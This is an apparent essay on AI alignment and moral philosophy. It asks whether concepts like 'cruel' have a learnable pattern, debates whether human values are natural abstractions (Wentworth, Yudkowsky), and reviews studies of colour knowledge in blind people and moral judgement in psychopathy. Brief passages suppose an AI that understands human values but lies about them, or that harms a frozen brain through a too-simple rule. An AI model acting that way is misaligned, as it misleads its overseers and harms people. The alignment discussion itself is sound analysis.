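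She admits that there is no knockdown argument for shapelessness, and none against it. McDowell himself claimed only that supervenience leaves the possibility open.

### Ten acts and a rule

Trying to write a rule for "cruel" helps show the difficulty. All ten acts in the table cause pain or distress, and most people would probably accept the labels. Several of the acts are variations on examples from Margaret Little and Kirchin, which Väyrynen quotes.

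| Act | Cruel? | Did the agent expect it to hurt? | Was it for the good of the one hurt? | Had they asked for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man kicks a dog for fun | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A doctor gives a frightened child a spinal tap to check for meningitis | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A boy mocks a classmate's stammer until he cries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A girl invites the whole class to her party except one boy, to upset him | Yes | Yes | No | No |
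| A driver runs over a cat she did not see | No | No | No | No |
| A father refuses chocolate to a crying child whose teeth are rotting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A nurse tells a dying man who insists on knowing that he won't live until spring, though she thinks he would be happier not knowing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another nurse tells a dying man the same thing to stop him talking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
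| A man leaves a rabbit unfed for a week because feeding it is boring | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A coach trains a boxer, at her own request, until she vomits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the rule "an act is cruel if it causes pain or distress", all ten acts count as cruel, which is correct for five. If we add that the agent must have expected the pain, the driver's act no longer counts as cruel, and the rule is correct for six. If we also require that the act was not for the good of the one hurt, the acts of the doctor, the father and the coach no longer count as cruel, and the rule is correct for nine. If we then require that the one hurt did not ask for the act, the rule is also correct for the first nurse, and so fits all ten.

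Then a surgeon takes bone marrow from a frightened four-year-old to save her brother. The surgeon expects it to hurt, it is not for the girl's own good, and she has not asked for it. The rule calls this cruel, and most of us would not. We could exempt acts that benefit somebody else, but that would also excuse a technician who drips shampoo into rabbits' eyes to find out whether a new formula stings. The rule has to compare the pain with the benefit. Let *p* be the amount of pain and *b* the benefit to others, and say that the act is cruel only if

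*p* > *w* × *b*,

where *w* is the amount of pain that a unit of benefit can excuse. Suppose the girl and the rabbits each suffer 5 units, the transplant is worth 100 and the shampoo 1. Any value of *w* between 0.05 and 5 gives the usual verdict on both. Now suppose that a laboratory causes the same 5 units of pain to test a hay-fever drug worth 10. Someone whose *w* is 0.2 will call the test cruel, since 5 is more than 2, and someone whose *w* is 1 will not.

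The earlier repairs needed more facts about the act, such as what the agent expected and what the patient had asked for, but to set *w* we need facts about the people who judge the act. If we studied the rabbits more closely, we would learn how much they suffer, but not how much suffering those people will accept for a better shampoo.

The rule also misses some cruelty. Suppose the staff of a nursing home dress a man with dementia as a clown and pass the photographs round, and he enjoys the attention. He isn't distressed, so the rule doesn't classify what they did as cruel. We could add a clause about humiliation, but to apply it the learner would have to know what people find degrading, and "degrading" is another evaluative word. The costume alone doesn't show whether someone is being humiliated, because the elderly man who dances for his parents also wears a colourful costume, and he honours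 them by it.

### The argument that there must be a pattern

These repairs offer some hope of finding a descriptive pattern, even though they may look like evidence for shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. Finally, she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. Each time, her verdict changes because she has learned another descriptive fact.

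Their argument, as Tsu presents it, starts from how people learn words:

1. People learn an evaluative word from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to acts they have never come across.
3. The best explanation is that the acts have something in common which the examples taught them, even if it is very complex.
4. So there is a pattern in the acts to which the word applies.

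They add that a word applies to things because of what those things are like. If wrong acts shared no descriptive pattern, it would be incredible that people apply "wrong" so consistently to them and to nothing else.

The ten acts help show what the argument assumes. Three yes-or-no questions have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of answers, and a rule must classify each combination as cruel or not cruel. The table contains five of the combinations, which leaves three open, so 2³ = 8 different rules fit all ten acts. In the three missing combinations, the agent did not expect to hurt anyone, and nearly everybody would say that such acts are not cruel. People therefore choose the same rule, although the examples don't force them to. With thirty questions there would be over a billion combinations, and nobody could encounter more than a tiny fraction of them.

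Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say that people agree because they have picked up the same pattern. Tsu, drawing on McDowell, suggests that people may instead agree because they share a form of life. They have similar interests and feelings, and find the same things outrageous, so they extend the word to the same new cases whether or not the acts have anything in common. He compares this to "jade", which people apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. He also points out that similarity depends on how one measures it, and that the argument leaves the measure unspecified. The choice of measure matters for learning, as it did for Wynn and colleagues' agents.

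Tsu's other replies are weaker. One, from Jay Garfield, is that a pattern simple enough for people to learn should be simple enough for somebody to have stated by now. But people recognise faces and ungrammatical sentences without being able to say how. Tsu also cites Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, which suggests that people learn the features of typical members of a category, not a feature that all members share. Her subjects took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that we learn rules with exceptions, for example that birds fly unless they are penguins. Both ideas count against there being a single common feature, but not against there being a pattern in the looser sense that matters to a learner, because a machine can also learn typical cases and exceptions.

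Tsu calls his defence of shapelessness limited, which seems fair. He only has to show that there might be no pattern in the acts themselves, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith have to show that there must be one. If he is right about where the agreement comes from, a learner can still make up for a missing pattern by studying the people who judge the acts.

### Other words that resist definition

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness is special to evaluative concepts. Even "horse" and "red" are hard to define in other terms. "A large animal with four legs, hooves and a mane" includes zebras and excludes a horse that has lost a leg. Väyrynen's own examples include "painful" and the names of biological structures. An embryo can sometimes lose a gene and still develop the same structure, so biologists may be unable to say what all instances of the structure have in common without using concepts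 from anatomy. If we can't say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty, that shows at most that cruelty doesn't reduce to something else, which is true of many things that have nothing to do with value.

He also thinks that some evaluative words have a shape once the context is clear. Someone is selfish if he prefers his own happiness to a sufficiently greater gain for others, and the context determines how much greater it has to be. If the threshold is ten units, every selfish choice gives up a gain for others that is more than ten units greater than the chooser's own, and one can understand that without the word "selfish". The weight *w* in the rule for cruelty plays a similar role to this threshold.

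If Väyrynen is right, shapelessness gives the strong claim little support. Networks recognise horses without being given a definition, and they learn categories of smell that have no simple chemical definition. So the contrast between "dog" and "cruel", which the objection to the convergence argument relies on, has to be in where the pattern comes from rather than in whether there is a definition. Part of what groups cruel acts together is how people weigh pain against benefit and what they find degrading.

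A pattern like that could exist, and a machine could learn it, even if describing it in non-evaluative terms would take volumes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a similar claim about the complexity of value-laden categories. A learner trained on too few human verdicts may learn a simpler rule instead. The rule with three questions fitted all ten acts, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions, so a network could match our verdicts on the dog and the dying men but classify the bone-marrow transplant as cruel.

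## The dispute over whether human values are natural abstractions

Yudkowsky gives an example of a learner that settles on too simple a rule. Programmers use examples to teach an AI which things are people. It may harm rocks and shoes if necessary, must not kill Alice, Bob or Carol, and should ask about chimpanzees and dolphins. The programmers don't think to include a brain that was frozen in the hope that doctors could one day revive its owner. By many simple measures, a frozen brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the AI will probably conclude that it may harm the brain. The programmers would have wanted it to treat the brain as a person until somebody showed otherwise.

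The example comes from *Value-laden*, Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. He calls a category value-laden when an agent needs a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires to identify its members reliably.

"Important side effect" is another such category. Suppose an AI has to cure cancer without important side effects. One drug raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%. Another raises serotonin by 5% and changes the patient's mood. Most people would worry more about the second drug, but an AI could predict both changes exactly and still fail to identify which one mattered.

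Yudkowsky attributes the difficulty to the length of the message the AI would need. Once it has learned biology, "any change in the patient" is a short message in its own vocabulary. "Any change that people would mind" may be very long, since people care about memory, fertility, looks and much else, with exceptions to each. It seems short to us because our brains already contain the list. He therefore suggests using a broader category where possible. The AI could minimize all side effects and ask a person about any that remained, so it would not need to know in advance which ones were important.

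Yudkowsky's discussion of poison also complicates the idea that a learner could find out what is poisonous from human biology. He agrees that biology shows what each substance does to the body. But he thinks "poisonous" also means something like "bad to give to a person", and people disagree about whether that applies to vodka. Even an equation that defines poison by serious illness leaves room for this disagreement, because somebody has to decide how ill is seriously ill. That decision makes no difference for cyanide. An AI that was right about cyanide and every other clear case could easily seem as if it would also be right about vodka.

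Being value-laden is different from being response-dependent. A concept counts as response-dependent because of what makes its application correct, and as value-laden because of how much a learner has to know about people. The bitterness of phenylthiocarbamide is response-dependent, but a learner can predict most of it from a single gene. Boyd's goodness doesn't depend on anybody's approval, so it isn't response-dependent, but it is value-laden because a learner would need to know a great deal about human needs to find it.

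Yudkowsky's notion is in some ways better suited to a dispute about learning, because it comes in degrees and doesn't require anyone to show that an equation is a priori. But how long the message has to be also depends on what the learner already knows, so a system that has built a detailed model of people might need only a short one.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth's best guess about where he and Yudkowsky disagreed was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters.

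Yudkowsky's answer, in a comment on the post, was more qualified. He would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement about affordances, the things a thinker can do with an object. For example, a chair is for sitting on only if the thinker can bend in the middle. He expected the least agreement about what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals.

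Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment that an AI could detect, and the AI may not have anything like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky allowed that this concept may be general enough to have some counterpart in an AI. But he regarded human values as heavily reflective, and thought that most people overlook this because they mistake the concept's boundary for a feature of the world.

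We can compare this with response-dependence by writing an equation in the first person:

An argument is easy to understand if and only if I would understand it with little effort.

When an AI uses this concept, "I" refers to the AI, so the concept covers different arguments than it does when a person uses it. A response-dependent concept need not work like this, because the responses that matter can be somebody else's. "Easy for humans to understand" depends on human responses, but it isn't reflective for an AI, since humans are part of the AI's environment. The difference between response-dependent and reflective concepts is hard to see when a person thinks about cruelty, because the person belongs to the group whose responses count. An AI doesn't belong to that group, so it could have a concept that tracks human responses without depending on its own.

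Readers of the comment had trouble applying the distinction. One list of examples classed "appealing" as a reflective concept, but not "apple", "gluon" or "marriage". Somebody objected that "marriage" is reflective too, since after a couple has had both an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest may say that they were never married while their friends say that they were. But the priest is relying on church law, which anyone can look up. The friends' own attitudes affect only whether they go by church law or civil law.

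Another reader contrasted human values with those of a robot that only tries to reduce the amount of blue in the universe. The robot's goal concerns the robot itself only to the extent that the robot is blue, whereas people care about their own feelings and want some control over their futures. This difference gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim about values. But a person's wish to control their future is still a fact about that person that others can learn.

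### Trees, values and a 10% chance

Wentworth's own argument goes back to *Alignment By Default* (2020), which describes a hypothetical computer model that simulates every molecule in some human beings. The model would predict everything they did, so in one sense it would contain their values, but nobody could find them there without knowing which patterns of molecules to look at. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest.

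Real networks don't have the capacity to track molecules, but they do represent trees, and researchers can often find the representation in a single unit or a simple combination of a few units. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, which omits details such as the arrangement of a tree's cells because noise soon wipes out their effects. He suggests that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. To the objection that values are too messy for this, since evolution assembled them from whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, he replies that evolution assembled trees too. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems that learn by prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

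A second stage of training would then have to make use of that representation. Suppose people rate the system's behaviour. The ratings will be an imperfect guide to what they value, but the system already has a model of human values and might score well simply by consulting it. For this to work, the ratings have to be good enough to point to human values, but too noisy for the system to work out exactly how the ratings come about and predict those instead. Wentworth says that there may be no such window. If the first stage succeeds, he gives the second a 10–20% chance. Multiplying the two stages gives

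0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14,

which agrees with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. For the long term he suggests perhaps half that.

A reviewer of the post restated the argument in terms of how many labelled examples a learner needs. A message of *n* binary digits, or bits, can pick out one rule from 2ⁿ possibilities. A yes-or-no label can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so a learner needs at least *n* labels to find the right rule. Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to describe what people value, so I have made up two figures for illustration. Suppose the description takes a million bits for a system that knows only chemistry. A system that already has a good model of people might need just 100 bits, to specify which part of the model to consult. The minimum number of labels then falls from a million to 100. Yudkowsky and Wentworth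 could therefore both be right, because the message could be very long for a system that knows about hormones and short for one that knows about people. The reviewer adds that the number of labels can't fall to zero, so the usual problems with human feedback remain.

Wentworth later wrote that nearly everybody he had talked to had misread the post. He was confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than people's idea of a tree. He also said that the 70% had been his probability that the claim about inputs and the natural abstraction hypothesis were both true, and that he would now put it at 85% or more. The misreading is understandable, since the post gives the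 70% for "a simple embedding of human values".

About a year and a half after Yudkowsky's comment, Wentworth replied that he agreed with much of it. He said that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as a human does. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident of this. But the AI would use that concept differently, so he warned against relying on our own intuitions about what it would do with it. He suggested that engineers could perhaps still use the concept, provided they didn't expect the AI to care about it.

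Wentworth also thought that the first jobs for a very powerful AI would be in science and engineering and need few reflective concepts. His example was running uploaded humans (computer simulations of particular people's brains). But Arbital gives this as an example of a value-laden task. Brains are probably chaotic, so no simulation will do exactly what the original would have done, and somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable. We would presumably accept a different choice of sandwich, but not epilepsy or psychosis. Yudkowsky suggests getting round this by requiring the simulation to preserve a broad list of brain properties, including many that nobody cares about. If that works, Wentworth may be right that the task needs little knowledge of human values, but somebody still has to make sure the list includes everything people do care about.

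### Predicting people

The main reply to the objection from response-dependence is that human reactions may depend on human internals, but so does everything that people strongly influence, as another commenter told Yudkowsky. An efficient predictor of such things should therefore represent human values more or less explicitly. For example, the price of ivory depends partly on how people feel about elephants, so representing those feelings would help a system predict the price.

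*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a question posted by the LessWrong user Not Relevant, makes the same point about language models. To predict everything on the internet, a model has to predict quarrels, apologies and gossip, and Not Relevant could not think of a simpler set of concepts that would do this well. Such a model would learn "betrayal" and "fairness" as it learns "trees", with about as much vagueness as people do.

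A system could in principle predict people without using any of their concepts. In the same discussion, Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, described an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Given an exam question, it could simulate the examiner as a physical object and write whatever would make the examiner's pen produce a tick, without having to work out what the question meant. Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work like this. A system with limited memory has to summarise people, and their reactions are an obvious thing to include.

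It is less clear which summary of human values a learner would choose. A thermostat's behaviour fits the description that it wants its sensor to be at 20 degrees, but also that it wants the room, or the whole world, to be at 20 degrees. One of Wentworth's commenters suggests that we are like thermostats to a superintelligent AI, so that identifying human concepts is a matter of interpretation and not just of fact. But people, unlike thermostats, can say which interpretation they accept. A man who gives up smoking can explain that he wanted to stop wanting cigarettes, and a learner can use his explanation as well as his behaviour.

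His explanation may be untrue, and people often don't live by the values they profess. One reader thinks this makes the whole idea of aligning an AI with human values incoherent. Another answers that a good predictor would represent both what people do and what they profess, since people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. The second reader also compares people trying to say what they would value on reflection to students working on a mathematics problem. Knowing the correct answer makes it easier to predict the students' mistakes, and knowing what people are trying to say could similarly help a system predict their clumsy attempts to state their values.

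The comparison is good if they are trying to say something definite. Lewis's ideal conditions might supply that meaning for some values. However, Putnam and Nozick had both thought hard about welfare spending and seemed no closer to agreeing. A predictor might need a different endpoint for each man, and on McDowell's view, knowing both would not show which was right.

A very good predictor might also stop using human concepts in its own thinking. To predict events much more accurately than people can, it might need a quite different picture of the world, and would keep ours only as a description of how people think. Historians of astronomy can similarly work out where Ptolemy would have expected to see Mars without believing that the planets circle the Earth. Such a system could treat cruelty as a concept it needs only for modelling people. That would be enough for it to apply the word correctly,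 just as an atheist can correctly apply "blasphemous".

The frozen brain is a less serious problem for a system of this kind. A classifier that had seen only rocks, shoes and three people would very likely misclassify it. A language model was probably trained on arguments about freezing brains and could predict that the programmers would want it to be careful. Yudkowsky's point still applies to cases that nobody has written about, especially if they raise considerations that made no difference before. The model has to infer how people would react to those cases, and it may do so badly.

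That is a reason to expect mistakes, but not to expect AI systems to fail to learn value concepts at all. Studies of language models' representations also count against such a failure. For example, *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) finds structured representations of human values.

### Natural for whom

Any civilisation that does geometry will probably form the concept of a sphere. Beings who had never met us would have no reason to think of the exact shape of a human body, but if they came here and had to design chairs or predict who could fit through a window, they would soon need some shorthand for it. So the shape of a human body is a natural abstraction for anyone who deals with humans, but not for minds in general.

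Human values could easily be natural in the second, narrower way. "Kosher" is a useful concept for predicting what observant Jews will buy, but someone who studied only animals would probably not form it. A learner that studied only medieval people would presumably not arrive at modern ideas of privacy either. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, but he accepts that the human versions may be natural only in an environment that consists mainly of human minds.

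The convergence argument depends on the first, broader kind of naturalness, because it starts from agreement between networks and humans about dogs and trees, which networks could reach without information about human reactions. The reply from predicting people relies on data about human reactions instead of that agreement. Someone who gives this reply therefore answers the strong claim but accepts the weak one.

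We can put this in terms of probabilities. Let *H* be the fact that a system has learned from a vast record of what people say and do. As before, *P* is the finding that networks share human perceptual concepts, and *V* is the hypothesis that they will share human concepts of value. According to the reply, Pr(*V* | *H*) is high. If we then learn *P* as well, we should expect

Pr(*V* | *H* and *P*) ≈ Pr(*V* | *H*),

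because a system that can follow an argument about betrayal is hardly likely to surprise us by recognising dogs.

The two sides may not be evenly matched. Wentworth said 70% partly because networks had a good record of forming simple representations of complicated things such as trees. If they do this with whatever is useful for prediction, a network that learns about human reactions may also represent them simply, which would give researchers a better chance of finding the representation. Success with trees is therefore some evidence about how a network would represent cruelty, but only if the network has data about people's reactions to learn from.

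### Cameras, gases and goals

Even the agreement about perceptual concepts may depend on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that explore the same world, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. Only the first is likely to form the concept "blue".

The post also has an example in which the systems differ only in their goals. An agent moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid and can turn each square black or white. It has too little memory to store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares. If it earns points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, it will probably learn to represent the two halves. If it earns points for black squares in the middle and white ones round the edge, it will represent the middle and the edge instead. This is a thought experiment, but the prediction seems reasonable.

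Wentworth's favourite example, a gas, turns out to have the same feature. Suppose we measure a gas as well as we can and want to know what it will be like a little later. Its pressure, volume and temperature tell us nearly everything that our measurements could:

Pr(later state | all our measurements) ≈ Pr(later state | pressure, volume, temperature).

This holds even if we care about the position of one particular particle. The particles collide so often that tiny errors soon become large, and nobody could predict where that particle will be without extraordinarily precise measurements. But what counts as "all our measurements" depends on our instruments. An observer who could measure that precisely could make better predictions, and would need more than those three numbers. Wentworth has agreed that natural abstractions depend on the observer in this way.

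He doesn't think differences in senses matter much for capable systems. People can't see infrared light, but we discovered it and built cameras that detect it. In a reply to the post, he says that systems with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough, and that the hypothesis would be false if generally capable systems with different goals failed to converge. An agent that plays only one game may need only the concepts for that game, but one that must handle many unfamiliar tasks will need most of the useful concepts in its environment, or the ability to learn them when needed.

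This answer is plausible for infrared light, which affects many things besides people. But to detect cruelty, a learner needs an instrument that reacts as people do, and the only such instruments so far are people and models of people. A capable system could build such a model, but in doing so it would be learning about people.

Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions form a discrete set. There is a concept of a tree, but no continuous range of slightly different concepts around it, so a learner that gets close to "tree" will end up with "tree". This is hard to claim for cruelty. In the rule for cruel acts, the weight *w*, which is how much pain a unit of benefit can excuse, could take any value. If nothing in the suffering of rabbits or the benefits of shampoo picks out one value, a learner that gets close to our concept of cruelty may stay close without ever reaching it. Perhaps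 people's judgements cluster around a few values of *w*, but then the discreteness would come from the people judging, not from the suffering or the benefits.

Networks also learn mostly from data that people produce, and people record what interests them, so there are far more photographs of birthday cakes than of drains. *Reality and Practice*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, accepts that networks are converging but denies that they must be converging on reality, because the end point that Huh and colleagues derive is only a statistic about the data. If people made the data, that statistic partly describes what they chose to record.

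There is some evidence that agreement between models depends on the inputs being close to the training data. Envisioning's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* summarises a December 2025 study by Edamadaka and colleagues, who compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models agreed with one another on inputs similar to their training data. On inputs far from it, most of them produced representations with little information.

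If convergence is largely a product of human data, the convergence argument loses its second premise, that the agreement comes from the structure of the world. Even so, its conclusion may become easier to accept for today's language models, because that data also contains our reactions to cruelty and betrayal. But we would have no reason to expect the conclusion to hold for a system trained only on protein structures or in a physics simulator.

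### Representing a value and acting on it

A system could have an accurate concept of cruelty without minding cruelty, just as people understand what stars and nation states are but hardly ever try to maximise the number of either. Yudkowsky has long insisted on this. He thinks the complexity of human values is a problem mainly because engineers have to get something complicated into an AI's *preferences*, and an accurate representation elsewhere in the system doesn't do that.

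*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) identifies a step between understanding human values and caring about them, which is reliably telling us which outcomes are good. A system may understand human values but lie about them or say nothing. If it reports them reliably, we can use its answers whether or not it cares. Barnett thought that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could already do this nearly as well as an average person. He took this as evidence that specifying human values was easier than researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had expected, but did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers. Nate Soares, one of those researchers, recalls people saying all along that an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

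So some of the best-known pessimists about AI do not hold the strong claim, at least about systems that are good at predicting people.

Having the concepts early may nevertheless affect what a system comes to want. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares training with natural selection. Selection could not have made our ancestors pursue genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are before they are trained to be honest or helpful, and Carlsmith thinks this makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. He still expects their motives to be strange in some ways.

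He also argues that small differences matter less if an AI's main job is to follow instructions safely. An image classifier can be useful without agreeing with people about every picture. If two systems draw the boundary of "cruel" in slightly different places, we may never notice as long as both handle ordinary requests. The difference becomes dangerous in a system that searches very hard for the best outcome by its own standard, because it may find one that is harmless by its concept but not by ours.

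In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes a plan to learn enough about abstraction to look through an AI's internal concepts, find a good target and redirect the AI's planning towards it. A good model of people would probably contain several candidate targets. One might represent what the AI's raters will approve of, and another what they would approve of if they knew more and had thought about it longer. If an act is wrong just when ordinary people as they are would condemn it, a fair sample of ratings measures the right thing. On Lewis's or McDowell's account it doesn't, and aiming at the first candidate would be a mistake. Even if the AI represented both candidates accurately, someone would still have to choose which one to target.

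## Studies of people: colour without sight, moral judgement without the usual feeling, and surveys on objectivity

An AI that represented cruelty without minding it would resemble the amoralist, someone who judges that an act is wrong and doesn't care. Moral philosophers have long argued about this character. David Brink thinks such people are possible, and concludes that believing an act is wrong need not give anyone a motive to avoid it, a view called externalism. Michael Smith, an internalist, thinks a moral belief does bring some motive with it, at least in a rational person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he compares the amoralist to a blind person who is good at using colour words.

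Smith imagines someone blind from birth who is connected to a machine that lets her feel, through her skin, what kind of light a surface reflects. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anybody else. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered colour words, since she applies them to the right things. Others would say that mastery also requires the ability to have colour experiences. Smith argues that her reliability can't settle the dispute, because both sides already accept that she is reliable. So an externalist can't show that the amoralist makes real moral judgements just by pointing out how accurately he labels acts.

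Suppose the blind woman says that some curtains are red, and a friend who saw them by candlelight says that they are brown. They seem to disagree, and she may well be right, which is hard to explain if she doesn't have the concept. But suppose her machine starts reporting that limes are red. She would have to ask sighted people whether it had broken, and on a response-dependent account their experiences are the standard it has to meet. Still, she could know all this and use "red" to mean whatever looks a certain way to sighted people, without knowing what that look is like. It seems reasonable to say that she has the concept but lacks the usual way of applying it.

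It is harder to credit the amoralist with beliefs about what is good. *The Externalist and the Amoralist* challenges externalists to explain how someone who believes something is good but doesn't care about it at all differs from someone who lacks that belief.

Her ability to predict who will object to an act, and what they will say, doesn't settle the question, because she could predict this just as well if she believed only that other people *call* the act wrong. Hare described speakers who mean only this as using moral words in inverted commas. On a response-dependent account, the inverted commas make little difference for "red", because what sighted people call red in good light is red, but they make a large difference for "wrong" if McDowell is right that an act must merit condemnation, not just receive it, to be wrong.

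Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to the comparison with colour. He argues that finding something morally desirable is not a response in the way that seeing a colour is a response to an object's power to produce that experience. If so, someone who lacks the usual moral feelings may be missing less than a blind person is, because some of what we call responding to value is closer to thinking about it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his earlier book's account of what makes it possible to criticise people's basic desires and looks for a better one in the nature of agency, but the point about reliability doesn't depend on the old account.

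Reliable judgements may also fall short of knowledge. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often identify what is there when made to guess. *Evaluative experiences* uses such cases to argue that a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief. But people with blindsight usually could see before the damage, so nobody doubts that they have the concepts they use to guess. People blind from birth provide better evidence about whether someone could acquire those concepts without ever having had the visual experience.

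### What people blind from birth know about colour

Real blind people, who don't have Smith's machine, learn about colour mainly from what others say, and they start early. Landau and Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes.

According to a 2023 *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many blind adults also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Saysani and colleagues (2018), among others, tested this by collecting judgements of how similar pairs of named colours are. They used multidimensional scaling to turn the judgements into a map on which similar colours lie close together. The blind participants' map resembled the colour wheel.

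Blind people may work out how colours relate in an unusual way. In one comparison of five groups, including people blind from birth and people who lost their sight later, blind adults seemed to sort colours by temperature, from warm to cool. Blind people also vary a good deal. When Saysani and colleagues later had people rate colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, some blind participants answered almost exactly as sighted people did and others did not. The group average can therefore be closer to sighted people's answers than most blind individuals' answers are.

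People with red-green colour blindness show that one person's map of colour words can differ from their map of colour appearances. Their similarity rankings produced the ordinary colour circle when they were given only the names of colours, but the circle collapsed along the line from red to green when they were shown the colours themselves. They had learned from other people that red and green are very different, so a test with words alone would not have revealed that the two colours looked alike to them.

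Blind people's associations with colour are likewise similar to sighted people's, but weaker or less complete. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), Saysani asked people to match tones of different pitch to named colours. Blind people chose much the same tones as sighted people, except that they did not distinguish red from green. *Learning about color from language* reports that the statistics of English text predict these associations for both groups, so language could supply many of them.

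A more searching test is whether blind people can reason about colours that nobody has told them about. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a study in which Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. They first asked for the usual colours of 54 objects, and measured how far the members of each group agreed with one another:

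*D* = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of answers and *nᵢ* is the number of people who gave the *i*-th colour word. *D* is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same. If 12 of 20 people say that an object is red and 8 say brown, *D* is (12 × 11 + 8 × 7) / (20 × 19), or about 0.49. Blind people agreed with one another much less than sighted people did.

The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that two things of the same kind would have the same colour. The groups were much more alike on this task. Both thought that two lemons were more likely to match than two cars, and both knew that two stop signs would probably match because their colour is part of how they work. With real objects, blind people drew the contrast between natural things and ordinary manufactured ones a little less sharply. But with objects the researchers had invented,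 there was no reliable difference between the groups in how they applied the contrast. Someone can evidently be unsure what colour a particular fruit is and still understand fairly well why things have the colours they do.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues studied how such reasoning might work by asking 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various manufactured objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and many colours would be useful for only one object in each pair. The correlation between each person's guesses and the average guesses of 40 of the sighted participants was 0.59 on average for blind people and 0.72 for the remaining sighted people. In both groups, the guesses correlated strongly (0.82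 and 0.84) with separate ratings of how much having many colours would help the object do its job.

One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. A sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful. The blind participant had worked out something about colour from knowing what people want. A person who had never felt disgust could presumably work out a good deal about what disgusts people in a similar way.

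According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Knowing that strawberries and cherries are both red apparently did little to make the two seem similar to them.

Brain scans suggest another difference. Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people while they answered questions about things such as rainbows and colours. Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people blind from birth, "red" produced activity in the same areas as "justice", and he compared how abstract red is for them to how abstract virtue is for sighted people. If that is right, most of us may already represent virtue much as blind people represent red, as something we know about largely through language. But we can infer little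 about a concept's content from where the brain processes it, and Caramazza called the answer far from definitive.

Blindness also differs from a lack of moral feeling in an important way. A blind person who picks up a shirt lacks both the experience of its colour and the information that sighted people use to tell what colour it is. Somebody without much sympathy can still see the man kick the dog and hear it yelp. In this respect they are more like Smith's imaginary woman, whose machine supplies the information without the experience, and the studies of real blind people probably underestimate how well someone in her position could do.

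### Moral judgement in people with psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, little remorse and a lack of empathy. People with psychopathy should have trouble with moral concepts if those concepts require the feelings these people lack.

The classic test relies on a distinction that children draw by about age three. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Psychologists call the first kind of breach conventional and the second moral. James Blair (1995) gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that his participants were in psychiatric hospitals under the legal category of psychopathic disorder. The psychopaths did not distinguish the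 two kinds of breach as the others did, and they referred less often to victims' welfare when explaining why acts were wrong.

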